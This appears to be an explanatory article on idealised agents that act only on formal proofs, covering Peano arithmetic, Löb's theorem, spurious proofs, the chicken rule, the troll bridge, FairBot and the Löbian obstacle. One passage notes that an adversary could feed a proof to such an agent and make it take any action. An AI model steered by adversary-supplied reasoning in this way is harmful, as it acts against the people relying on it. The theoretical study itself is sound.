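# Agents that act only when they can prove their goal will be met

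## What is an agent that acts only on a proof?

A proof-gated agent is an idealised computer program that performs an action only after finding a formal proof that the action will achieve its goal. When it finds no proof, it does nothing. Logicians and AI theorists study such agents on paper. The rule is simple enough that they can prove theorems about what these agents will and will not do, even when an agent can build another of the same kind.

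Much of the literature starts from a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. It came out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft, Yudkowsky (2013) described the draft's subject as agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with the same goals, which approve others in turn. A single agent in that sequence needs a goal, a list of actions and a formal theory to prove things in.

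### Formal theories and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory consists of a precise language, axioms written in that language, and rules for deriving further sentences. The lecture notes *Provability Logic* (Church 2019) define a formal proof as a sequence of formulas in which every line is an axiom, an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The main rule is modus ponens, by which B follows from A and "A → B" (if A, then B). Such proofs are tedious to write out in full, and even A → A takes five lines in the system Church uses. But checking a proof takes no insight, because a mechanical procedure can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, and so whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

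These agents usually use Peano arithmetic (PA), or a theory that extends it, for their proofs. PA is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (s, "the next number after"), plus and times, along with the usual logical symbols. The numeral for 2 is s(s(0)). Some of the axioms define how successor, addition and multiplication behave, such as x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). These two axioms prove that 2 + 1 = 3, since 2 + s(0) = s(2 + 0) = s(2), which is 3. The remaining axioms express induction. If 0 has a property, and s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms, because there is one induction axiom for each property the language can express, but a program can recognise every one of them.

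"First-order" means that "for all" ranges over numbers and not over sets of numbers. Yudkowsky's posting gives a practical reason for using first-order logic: logicians already have much standard machinery for making first-order theories describe themselves. But it also says that first-order logic fits most real environments poorly, outside a computer chip.

### Programs and proofs as numbers

PA can describe programs, registers and proofs, even though it has no words for them, because each is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode any finite string. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns 1 to the symbol "0" and 5 to "=", so the formula "0 = 0" corresponds to the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives the formula's code, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factorising a code recovers the sequence. The code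 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it stands for the sequence 1, 2, which in that scheme is the numeral for one.

A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be given a number in the same way. The numbers are huge even for short sequences. A list whose only line is "0 = 0" has the code 2 to the power 2430, which has 732 digits. Nobody needs to calculate with such codes, but a mechanical procedure must be able to convert text to a number and back.

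A running program can be encoded in the same way. The complete state of a machine at one moment (its memory and its place in the program) is a finite string, so it has a code, and so does a run, which is a sequence of states. "This program halts after 40 steps with output 7" becomes an arithmetical sentence about a number that encodes 40 successive states, each following from the last by the machine's rules. Church states the relevant theorem, that every computable function is represented by a formula for which the theory proves the right output for each input. This holds even for Robinson arithmetic, a far weaker theory without the induction axioms. PA therefore proves every true bounded claim, meaning one that a finite computation can check, such as "the register holds 6 at step 1,000", and disproves every false one.

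Proof checking is a computation of this kind, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf(p, φ) that holds exactly when p is the code of a proof of the sentence φ. The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is a number p such that Prf(p, φ)", which means that φ is provable in a particular theory.

If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, since the proof has a code that can be checked in finitely many steps. If φ has no proof, PA can still show for each number in turn that it does not encode a proof of φ, but these separate results do not amount to a proof that no number does. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program can list the provable sentences, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it is provable. An agent that searches for a proof can therefore discover that one exists, but in general it cannot discover that none does.

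### Consistent is not the same as true

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A proof-gated agent needs at least a consistent theory, because an inconsistent one proves every sentence, including "pressing this button achieves the goal" for every button. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

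The standard example of a consistent theory that proves something false comes from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Let Con(PA) be the sentence "no number encodes a PA-proof of 0 = 1". Suppose PA is consistent, so that it does not prove Con(PA), and add "PA is inconsistent" to it as a new axiom. The enlarged theory is consistent, because if it contained a contradiction, PA could prove by reductio that the new axiom is false, and that would be a proof of Con(PA). But the new axiom is false, since there is no PA-proof of 0 = 1. The enlarged theory also proves that a program that searches all PA-proofs for a proof of 0 = 1, and stops if it finds one, will eventually stop, when in fact the program runs forever.

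A false theory can be free of contradiction because it can have a model other than the ordinary numbers. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model satisfies the same axioms, including the laws of addition and multiplication, but also contains extra elements larger than every ordinary number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that no theory to which Gödel's first theorem applies can exclude such models. PA has models of both kinds, but the theory "PA plus PA is inconsistent" has only nonstandard ones. It proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and it also proves, for each ordinary number separately, that this number does not encode one, so the number that does must be one of the extra elements. In such a model, the program above "stops" after a nonstandard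 number of steps, which means that it never stops on a real machine.

### The rule of action

Let T be the agent's theory: PA or something stronger, together with axioms that describe the agent's surroundings. Let G be a sentence stating that the goal is met, and b an action. The rule is:

> Do b only if you have found a proof in T of "the agent does b → G".

Suppose T is sound. Whenever the agent does b, the proved sentence and its first half are both true, so G is true. When the agent finds no proof, it takes no action, and the result is the null outcome, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write as ∅. An observer who trusts T can therefore be sure in advance that the result will be either ∅ or G, without knowing which action the agent will choose.

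The null outcome is usually described as harmless, but that is an assumption about the situation, and the rule does nothing to make it true. Leaving two computer registers alone hurts nobody, but a controller that fails to open a cooling valve may wreck the plant. Whoever sets up the problem has to choose a case in which inaction is acceptable. The rule also does not rank the actions that pass. If T proves that each of five actions achieves G, the agent may take whichever it proves first, even if that action is wasteful.

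As a program, the agent is short:

```
agent(T, G, actions, N):
    for each text p of at most N symbols, shortest first:
        for each b in actions:
            if p is a proof in T of "the agent does b → G":
                do b
                stop
    do nothing                  # null outcome
```

The number N is the search bound. Without it, an agent with no provable action would search forever and never reach the last line, because there is no general method for recognising when no proof exists. The bound ensures that the program always ends, but it also makes the agent weaker, because the agent misses any proof longer than N symbols.

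The search bound limits how long the agent looks for a proof, while a deadline is part of the goal. For example, G may state that the registers hold the right numbers by step 1,000. An agent can have a search bound of a million steps and a goal due at step two million. If the search can take 5,000 steps and the goal is due at step 1,000, the agent may find a proof too late to use it. A theory that describes the agent's timing correctly will not prove that an action meets the goal if the action would miss the deadline.

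Whether G has a deadline makes a large difference. "G by step t" is a bounded claim, which we can settle by running the world for t steps. "G at some time" is an eventuality claim. If it is true, some finite stretch of history will show it, but no finite stretch can show that it is false, because the event might still happen later. An agent with this kind of goal therefore never reaches a step at which it has failed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes how naive reasoning in one such formal model lets an agent put off an important task forever.

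### Two registers

For example, an agent might be in a small, fully known world with two registers that both start at 0. Its goal is for the two numbers to have a sum of 8 and a product of 12. The sum and product are both 0 at first, so the goal is not yet met and doing nothing will not meet it.

Let each available action write one pair of numbers into the registers, and let T contain, for each pair, an axiom stating that the registers then hold those numbers. Among the texts the agent checks, sooner or later, is a full version of this proof:

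```
1. The agent writes (2, 6) → first = 2 and second = 6     axiom about the registers
2. 2 + 6 = 8                                              PA
3. 2 × 6 = 12                                             PA
4. The agent writes (2, 6) → first + second = 8
                             and first × second = 12      from 1, 2, 3
```

Proving line 3 in the official language means applying the multiplication axiom six times, with an addition at each stage. Line 4 has the form "the agent does b → G", so the agent writes 2 and 6, and the goal is met. The proof verifies that 2 and 6 are an answer, but it doesn't solve the pair of equations or show that the answer is unique. Writing 6 and 2 would also have met the goal, and which answer the agent writes depends on the order of its search.

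Writing 3 and 5 is a wrong action. The sum is right but the product is 15, so T proves "the agent writes (3, 5) → not G". T could also prove "the agent writes (3, 5) → G" only if it proved that the agent does not write 3 and 5, because in logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. In this example T describes the registers but not how the agent chooses, so T does not prove this if it is consistent. That guarantee no longer holds once T also describes the agent's own program. What happens then depends on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about theories that can prove statements about their own proofs.

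If N is too small for the proof above, the loop runs to its end and both registers stay at 0. The agent has shown only that no proof of N symbols or fewer exists, not that the goal is unattainable. It would behave the same way if the goal were a sum of 8 and a product of 17, which no two real numbers satisfy, so someone watching the registers could not tell an impossible goal from one whose proof is too long.

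### Why proof is the test

All this is far more than a program with two registers needs, but its inventors cared about programs that rewrite themselves over and over. In his posting, Yudkowsky states the requirement in terms of probability. The total chance of catastrophe should not contain a significant separate contribution from every rewrite, because small independent risks add up. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the chance of coming through a billion rewrites intact is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein started instead from the desired overall chance of success in an August 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. For a 99% chance of success overall, a risk below one in 100 billion at each step would be enough, which is correct for a run of a billion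 rewrites.

Testing cannot deliver figures like that, but proof might. If the axioms are true, everything derived from them is true, however many derivations there are and however long they run. The agent therefore risks error once, in accepting the axioms, instead of a billion times. This argument requires the axioms to be what Yudkowsky calls "semantically true". That condition is soundness, and a theory can be consistent without meeting it.

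Another proposal came from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, who said he would first try a martingale, a kind of statistical process that can make its failures coincide, so that the overall risk stays bounded over very long periods even with some randomness at every step. Fallenstein agreed that this was more flexible, but told Muehlhauser that most steps would still require extreme confidence, and that no experiment could provide it because nobody can test in advance how an early rewrite will turn out once the system has become vastly more capable. This is a good argument against relying on large samples. Fallenstein also claimed that formally verified proof is the only known way to get such confidence, but that is a judgement about the methods available in 2013 and does not follow from the argument.

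A proof about a program covers only an ideal computer, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a real one. Fallenstein proposed using logic to establish what the program does on perfect hardware, and error correction and probabilistic reasoning to deal with real hardware. Fallenstein called the agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model" and did not expect a realistic AI to find literal proofs that its actions lead to good outcomes. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in his post that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended the paper with an analogy to chess, arguing that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, but that someone who could not describe even the unlimited player would not understand the game well enough to build a limited one. He added that nobody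 can be certain the analogy holds.

One commenter on the posting argued that self-improving systems can be modelled in a great many ways, perhaps ten billion of them equally likely to matter, so work on any one will probably turn out to be irrelevant. A reply conceded that the formalism does not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities. The formalism relies on logic being monotonic, meaning that new premises never cancel an old conclusion, and probabilistic reasoning lacks this property. But the reply added that one can state this limitation precisely only once there is a definite formalism.

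## What happens when the agent reasons about its own action?

In the two-register example, T described the registers but not the agent. Suppose T also contains the agent's program. "The agent does b" is then an arithmetical claim about that program's output, and T may prove or disprove it before the agent acts. If the agent acts on such a proof, its action helps determine whether the proved sentence is true. This circularity can make an agent choose $5 over $10 even though all its axioms are true. It can also lead two programs to cooperate in a game where each would normally do better by defecting.

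### Self-reference in programs and sentences

An agent that reasons about its own program needs the program's text. The program cannot simply include a full copy of itself, because the copy would need to include another copy, and so on. Programmers get round this by storing a template with a gap in it and filling the gap with a quotation of the template. *Löb's Theorem* (2016), a paper on self-referring programs, gives this example in the language Python:

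```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The string T (unrelated to the theory T) holds the text of both lines, with %s marking where the string itself belongs. The second line replaces %s with a quoted copy of the string and prints the result, which is the exact text of the program. Such programs are called quines. An agent can assemble its own source text in the same way, then search for proofs about it instead of printing it.

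The diagonal lemma does the same for sentences. Write ⌜θ⌝ for the numeral that encodes the formula θ. The lemma is that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). In other words, ψ is equivalent to the claim that ψ's own code has the property F. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a more general version, and the simple case takes only a few lines. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the formula applied to its own code. This is mechanical substitution, so T can represent it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). Then:

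```
ψ  =  β(⌜β⌝)              definition of ψ
   ↔  F(e(⌜β⌝))           definition of β
   ↔  F(⌜β(⌜β⌝)⌝)         e applies β to its own code
   =  F(⌜ψ⌝)              definition of ψ
```

Here β is the template, and applying it to its own code fills the gap.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Anyone who trusts T will accept "if C is provable in T, then C", written □C → C, for every sentence C. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □C → C only for sentences C that it already proves. An agent that reasons in T has the same trouble when it tries to show that a successor can be trusted. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*. If C is "0 = 1", then □C → C amounts to "T is consistent", so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

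The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) groups together as the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one more application of modus ponens gives a proof of B.
- Inner necessitation: T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, but now T itself proves that it works.

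The idea behind the proof comes from Curry's paradox. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it has no formula for the truth of its own sentences. But it has a formula for provability, and by the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then C".

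T proves each of these lines:

```
 1.  □C → C                       assumption of the theorem
 2.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → C)                 diagonal lemma
 3.  □(ψ → (□ψ → C))              necessitation, from 2
 4.  □ψ → □(□ψ → C)               distribution, from 3
 5.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □C)              distribution, from 4
 6.  □ψ → □□ψ                     inner necessitation
 7.  □ψ → □C                      from 5 and 6
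 8.  □ψ → C                       from 7 and 1
 9.  ψ                            from 8 and 2
10.  □ψ                           necessitation, from 9
11.  C                            from 8 and 10
```

Line 1 is the assumption that if C is provable, then C is true. Line 2 introduces ψ, and line 3 is the statement that one half of line 2 is provable. A proof of ψ could therefore be turned into a proof of "if ψ is provable, then C" (line 4). Combining that with a proof that ψ is provable would give a proof of C (line 5). Checking a proof of ψ is itself a proof that ψ is provable (line 6), so a proof of ψ is enough to produce a proof of C (line 7). C would then be true by the assumption in line 1 (line 8). Line 8 is what ψ states, so T has proved ψ (line 9). Therefore ψ is provable (line 10), and C follows (line 11).

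The proof uses the assumption only once, at line 8, and doesn't depend on the meaning of C. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) conjectured that a more illuminating proof could avoid ψ by constructing a whole proof that refers to itself.

Löb's theorem matters for agents because their programs can satisfy its assumption, which is that T proves □C → C. If an agent would make C true on finding a proof of C, then T can usually prove □C → C from the agent's code alone.

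### The agent that takes $5

*Embedded Agency* shows how this can go wrong. In the version that *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. It has the source code of itself and of its very simple universe:

```
agent:
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "(agent takes 5 → payoff is x) and (agent takes 10 → payoff is y)"
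        with x and y from {0, 5, 10} and x > y
    if the search succeeds: take 5
    otherwise: take 10

universe:
    pay the amount that the agent takes
```

It looks as if the search must fail, because $10 really is better. But let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes 10 the payoff is 0". T can prove □S → S as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. S has the form that the agent looks for, since 5 > 0. The agent therefore finds this proof, or another of the same form before it, and takes 5.
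3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take 10. The second half of S is then an "if … then" sentence with a false first half, so it is true as well.
5. So S is true.

By Löb's theorem, T proves S. An agent that searches for long enough finds a proof and takes the $5.

T has proved only true statements here. S is true because the agent does take 5. But "agent takes 10 → payoff is 0" is true only because the agent does not take 10, so it is a mistake to use it to predict what taking 10 would bring. A proof of such a statement is called spurious. Searching longer doesn't help, since a short search would fail to find the proof and leave the agent with the $10. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it pays.

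The example is a little rigged, since a successful search always leads to the $5. A fairer example would use an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions pay, then takes the better one. If this agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But *Embedded Agency* warns that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they barely get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, whereas a genuine proof has to work through all the complications. Making the agent uncertain about its hardware often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that 95% case. And if it would take the other action only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it may expect that action to go badly because of the damage.

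*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how the search order matters. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a family of decision rules for settings where the world may depend on what the agent's algorithm would do. The paper's agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove the action would bring. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

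Suppose the agent tries payoff 5 first for the $5 bill and payoff 0 first for the $10 bill. If T proved "the agent does not take 10", it would also prove "agent takes 10 → payoff is 0", so the agent would store 0 for the $10 bill. Since it stores 5 for the $5 bill, it would take the $5. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that if "the agent does not take 10" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent does not take the $10.

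This derivation works only because T can prove what order the agent searches in. Otherwise, the existence of a proof that taking 10 pays 0 would not let T conclude that the agent finds that proof before any other about taking 10. Benson-Tilsen also proved that a search order guarantees the best result in this class of problems if and only if the agent tries the highest possible payoff first for every action.

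### Playing chicken

A direct remedy is to make the agent defy any proof that it will not take an action. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives such a rule and credits the idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks each action a, and if T proves that the agent will not do a, the agent does a at once. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the rule never applies, the agent finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

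In the choice between $5 and $10, suppose T proved "agent takes 10 → payoff is 0". T also proves "agent takes 10 → payoff is 10", which follows from the universe's code alone. The payoff cannot be both 0 and 10, so T would prove that the agent does not take 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take 10, so T would have proved something false. A sound theory proves only true statements, so the only payoff it can prove for taking 10 is the real one, and the agent takes the $10.

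Slepnev first wrote that the theory T would be inconsistent if the agent took an action that T proved it would not take. A reader corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound". The right word depends on whether the agent is an ordinary program. Suppose it searches for proofs up to a bound, finds a proof in T that it will not take 10, and takes 10. Its run is a finite computation, so T also proves that it takes 10, which makes T inconsistent. For an ordinary program, then, the rule never applies if T is consistent.

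Slepnev's agent uses an oracle, and for such an agent a consistent theory is not enough. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent. Suppose the agent applies the chicken rule to the $10 first and then to the $5. T proves that T is inconsistent, and therefore that T proves every statement, including "the agent does not take the $10". So T proves that the rule will make the agent take the $10, and hence that the agent will not take the $5. But because T is in fact consistent, it has no proof that the agent won't take the $10. The oracle reports this, and the agent moves on to the $5. T does prove that the agent won't take the $5, so the rule makes the agent take it.

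Even with a sound theory, the rule has a drawback. Benson-Tilsen complained that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and he was unsure whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. But the opposite policy is worse. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that does a whenever it encounters a proof that it will do a. A proof of "the agent does a" would then make that sentence true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, however bad a is. The agent therefore takes whichever action the first such proof names, whether it finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

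### Does a proof-gated agent need the extra rule?

A proof-gated agent does b once it has proved "the agent does b → G". It may therefore already play chicken, meaning that it does b when there is a proof that it won't, without a separate rule. Suppose T has a proof, n symbols long, that the agent does not do b. A few more lines, c symbols in total, turn this into a proof of "the agent does b → G" for any G, because the first half has been proved false. If the search bound N is at least n + c, and the agent has not already acted, it finds the longer proof and does b, contrary to the original proof.

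The argument is correct, but it covers only proofs that the agent reaches, and the agent stops at its first success. If it first finds a proof in favour of writing 2 and 6 in the registers, it writes them and stops searching. T can then consistently prove that the agent does not write 6 and 2, because that proof comes later in the search order and the agent never reaches it.

The bound N also limits the argument. Suppose the agent finds no proof and does nothing. T can prove this with a proof that checks every step of the failed search, so for every action, T can prove that the agent does not take it. If T is consistent, each of these proofs must be longer than N − c symbols, or the agent would have extended it and acted. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a system can prove that a particular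 bounded search fails, but perhaps not within the length that the search allowed.

Within these limits, a proof-gated agent handles the $5 and $10 well. Let G be "the payoff is 10". There is a short, legitimate proof of "the agent takes 10 → payoff is 10", so with a reasonable N the agent will find some proof and act on it. If T is sound, G is then true, so the agent must have taken the $10. A spurious proof that taking 10 pays nothing has no effect, because the agent never searches for proofs against an action.

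To get as much as possible from a known list of payoffs, the agent can search for a way to get 10, then 5, and so on down the list. Benson-Tilsen's result requires it to start with the highest payoff.

### The troll bridge

The troll bridge puzzle shows that agents protected against spurious proofs can still reason strangely. The post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if PA, the agent's theory, is inconsistent. Crossing has utility 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if not, and staying put has utility 0. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility.

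Let B be "the agent crosses → payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10, or that it pays 0 and ties with staying put.
3. Together with B, this gives two different payoffs for crossing, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent's run is a finite computation that ends with it crossing, so PA also proves that it crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
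5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So a proof of B would make B true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The agent stays where it is, although PA is consistent and the troll had no reason to act.

One commenter on the post thought this was perfectly sane, reasoning roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. This argument is sound for an agent that acts only on proof. The agent cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe, and it rightly does nothing.

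The post accepts that decision but criticises the reasoning behind it. The agent should be unsure what would happen, but it is certain of an explosion, as though walking onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. A commenter compares this to a chess player who assumes that only a lunatic would make a particular move, expects to play like a lunatic after making it, and so rejects the move without examining it.

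The probabilistic version is a more serious problem because the agent makes the wrong choice. It assigns probabilities that respect logic and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, staying put if there is a tie. It also has a chicken rule: if the probability that it crosses is zero, it crosses. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar Löbian argument makes the agent certain that crossing has a payoff of −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a payoff of only −0.000001 and a safe crossing had a payoff of 10. Forced random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes crossings made at random. According to the post, a learning agent of this kind may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop crossing.

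One objection is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. The post replies that the troll can be changed to match. That answers the objection, but each version then needs an environment built to punish one particular reason for acting. In the comments, the post's author says that this sort of case is not high on their list of concerns. The troll bridge is better as a test of theories than as a forecast. The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs in ordinary problems, but it does not give the agent a sensible view of what would happen if it acted differently. A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, looks for a theory that handles the bridge correctly while still giving probability 1 to everything proved. It mentions that an easy way to pass is to give the agent a separate notion of what its actions cause.

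### FairBot, where Löb's theorem helps

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

Now let the players be programs that can read each other's source code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but a single added comment in the opponent's code would put an end to that. FairBot looks at what its opponent does instead:

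```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    search for a proof, under k symbols long, that
        opponent(FairBot_k) = cooperate
    if the search succeeds: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, neither seems able to act before the other does. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

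The argument is simplest if we first ignore the limit k. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, then FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates, which makes P true. T can prove this from the code, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) credits this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The logic is the same as in the $5 case, but here both players want the self-fulfilling sentence to be true.

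FairBot is also hard to exploit. If T is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only when T proves that the opponent will cooperate. If the opponent always halts, consistency is enough, because T proves what the opponent does and a consistent T cannot also prove the opposite. FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which gets it 2 when defecting would get it 3.

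A real program needs the limit k, and Löb's theorem does not cover that case. FairBot_k cooperates only if there is a proof of P under k symbols long, written □ₖP. From the code, T proves □ₖP → P, which is weaker than □P → P. Even if P is provable, the shortest proof could have more than k symbols, and then both programs would find no proof and defect.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem accounts for proof length. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof within the limit f(k), then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

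The proof follows the eleven lines above, with a length attached to each □. Combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A adds only a constant number of symbols. Turning a proof into a proof that it exists makes it longer, and Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional for practical systems. The theorem works because a single proof of fixed length covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k takes little more than writing k down, and even 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. The length of the proof therefore grows with the logarithm of k, while the budget of FairBot_k grows with k itself, so the proof fits once k is large enough. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other does.

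Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that an agent reasoning in first-order logic cannot rule out nonstandard models. The threshold k̂ might then be a nonstandard number, and no machine could search that far. This objection fails against Critch's theorem because Critch chooses k̂ from outside the system, as an ordinary number. It would be fair if we had only a proof, in a consistent but false theory, that some threshold exists.

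Ten years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a different flaw while checking open problems for Levine. The published proof of the bounded theorem had a gap, and the model proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, using their own proof system.

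Levine listed the question of how large k has to be as an open problem in September 2026. Solving it would have to start with establishing, inside a specific proof system, the growth condition that Critch's theorem requires. Without a figure for k̂, we know that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if their budget is large enough, but not whether any computer could provide that budget.

The outcome of some matches does not depend on k. One is FairBot_k against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell left the result of this match open, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their own system by a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot_k into CupodBot and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must play opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector,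 so for every k it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

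## Why can the agent not approve a copy of itself?

FairBot only has to know what its opponent does in one game, but an agent that builds another agent has to know that its goal will be met whatever the new agent goes on to do. Suppose that the builder (the parent) and the new agent (the child) reason in the same theory T, have the same goal G and act only when they can prove that G will be met. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the obvious argument for building this child fails at one step because of Löb's theorem, even though the child looks like the safest thing the parent could build. They called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

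### The step that the parent cannot take

Building the child is an action, so the parent needs a proof in T of "the parent builds the child → G". The natural proof has five lines:

```
1. The parent builds the child → the child does some action b
2. The child does b → □(the child does b → G)
3. □(the child does b → G) → (the child does b → G)
4. The child does b → G                                from 2 and 3
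5. The parent builds the child → G                     from 1 and 4
```

Line 1 assumes the parent knows that the child will find an action to take. Otherwise the parent can prove at most "G or the null outcome", which may be good enough. Line 2 follows from the child's code, since the child acts only after finding a proof. The problem is line 3, which Fallenstein explained to Muehlhauser as the step from "the new version has proved that this action is good" to "this action is good".

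The parent does not know which action the child will choose, so it needs line 3 for every b. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a particular b only if it already proves "the child does b → G". Suppose the child's job is the two-register problem. T already proves "the child writes (2, 6) → G". But writing 3 and 5 misses the goal, so T can prove "the child writes (3, 5) → G" only by proving that the child won't write them. To do that without line 3, the parent would have to repeat the child's entire search and confirm that it never leads to 3 and 5.

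The parent does not have this problem with a proof it can see. If t is a particular text, T proves "if t is a proof of C, then C", because T can prove whether or not t is a proof of C. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a post about a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky, pointed out that this isn't enough to justify a rewrite. The parent needs a single theorem that covers all possible proofs, including those the child has yet to find, and proving a separate theorem about each text does not give it one.

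The agent's designers take line 3 for granted. As Fallenstein said, they trust proofs in T, or they would have given the agent a different theory. They could give the agent line 3 as an axiom, but this produces a new theory, T′, whose extra axioms are about proofs in T. A parent that reasons in T′ can approve a child that reasons in T, but to approve a child that reasons in T′, the parent would need line 3 for proofs in T′. If T′ contained "if T′ proves C, then C" for every sentence C, then by Löb's theorem T′ would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

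### Professor Quirrell's game

Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, restated the obstacle as a game. The player starts with one point. Professor Quirrell, a devious teacher from the Harry Potter books, shows the player the source code of a program. The player can take the winnings and end the game, double down, or self-destruct and lose everything. Doubling down doubles the score, and Quirrell then shows another program. This time the program from the previous round chooses instead of the player.

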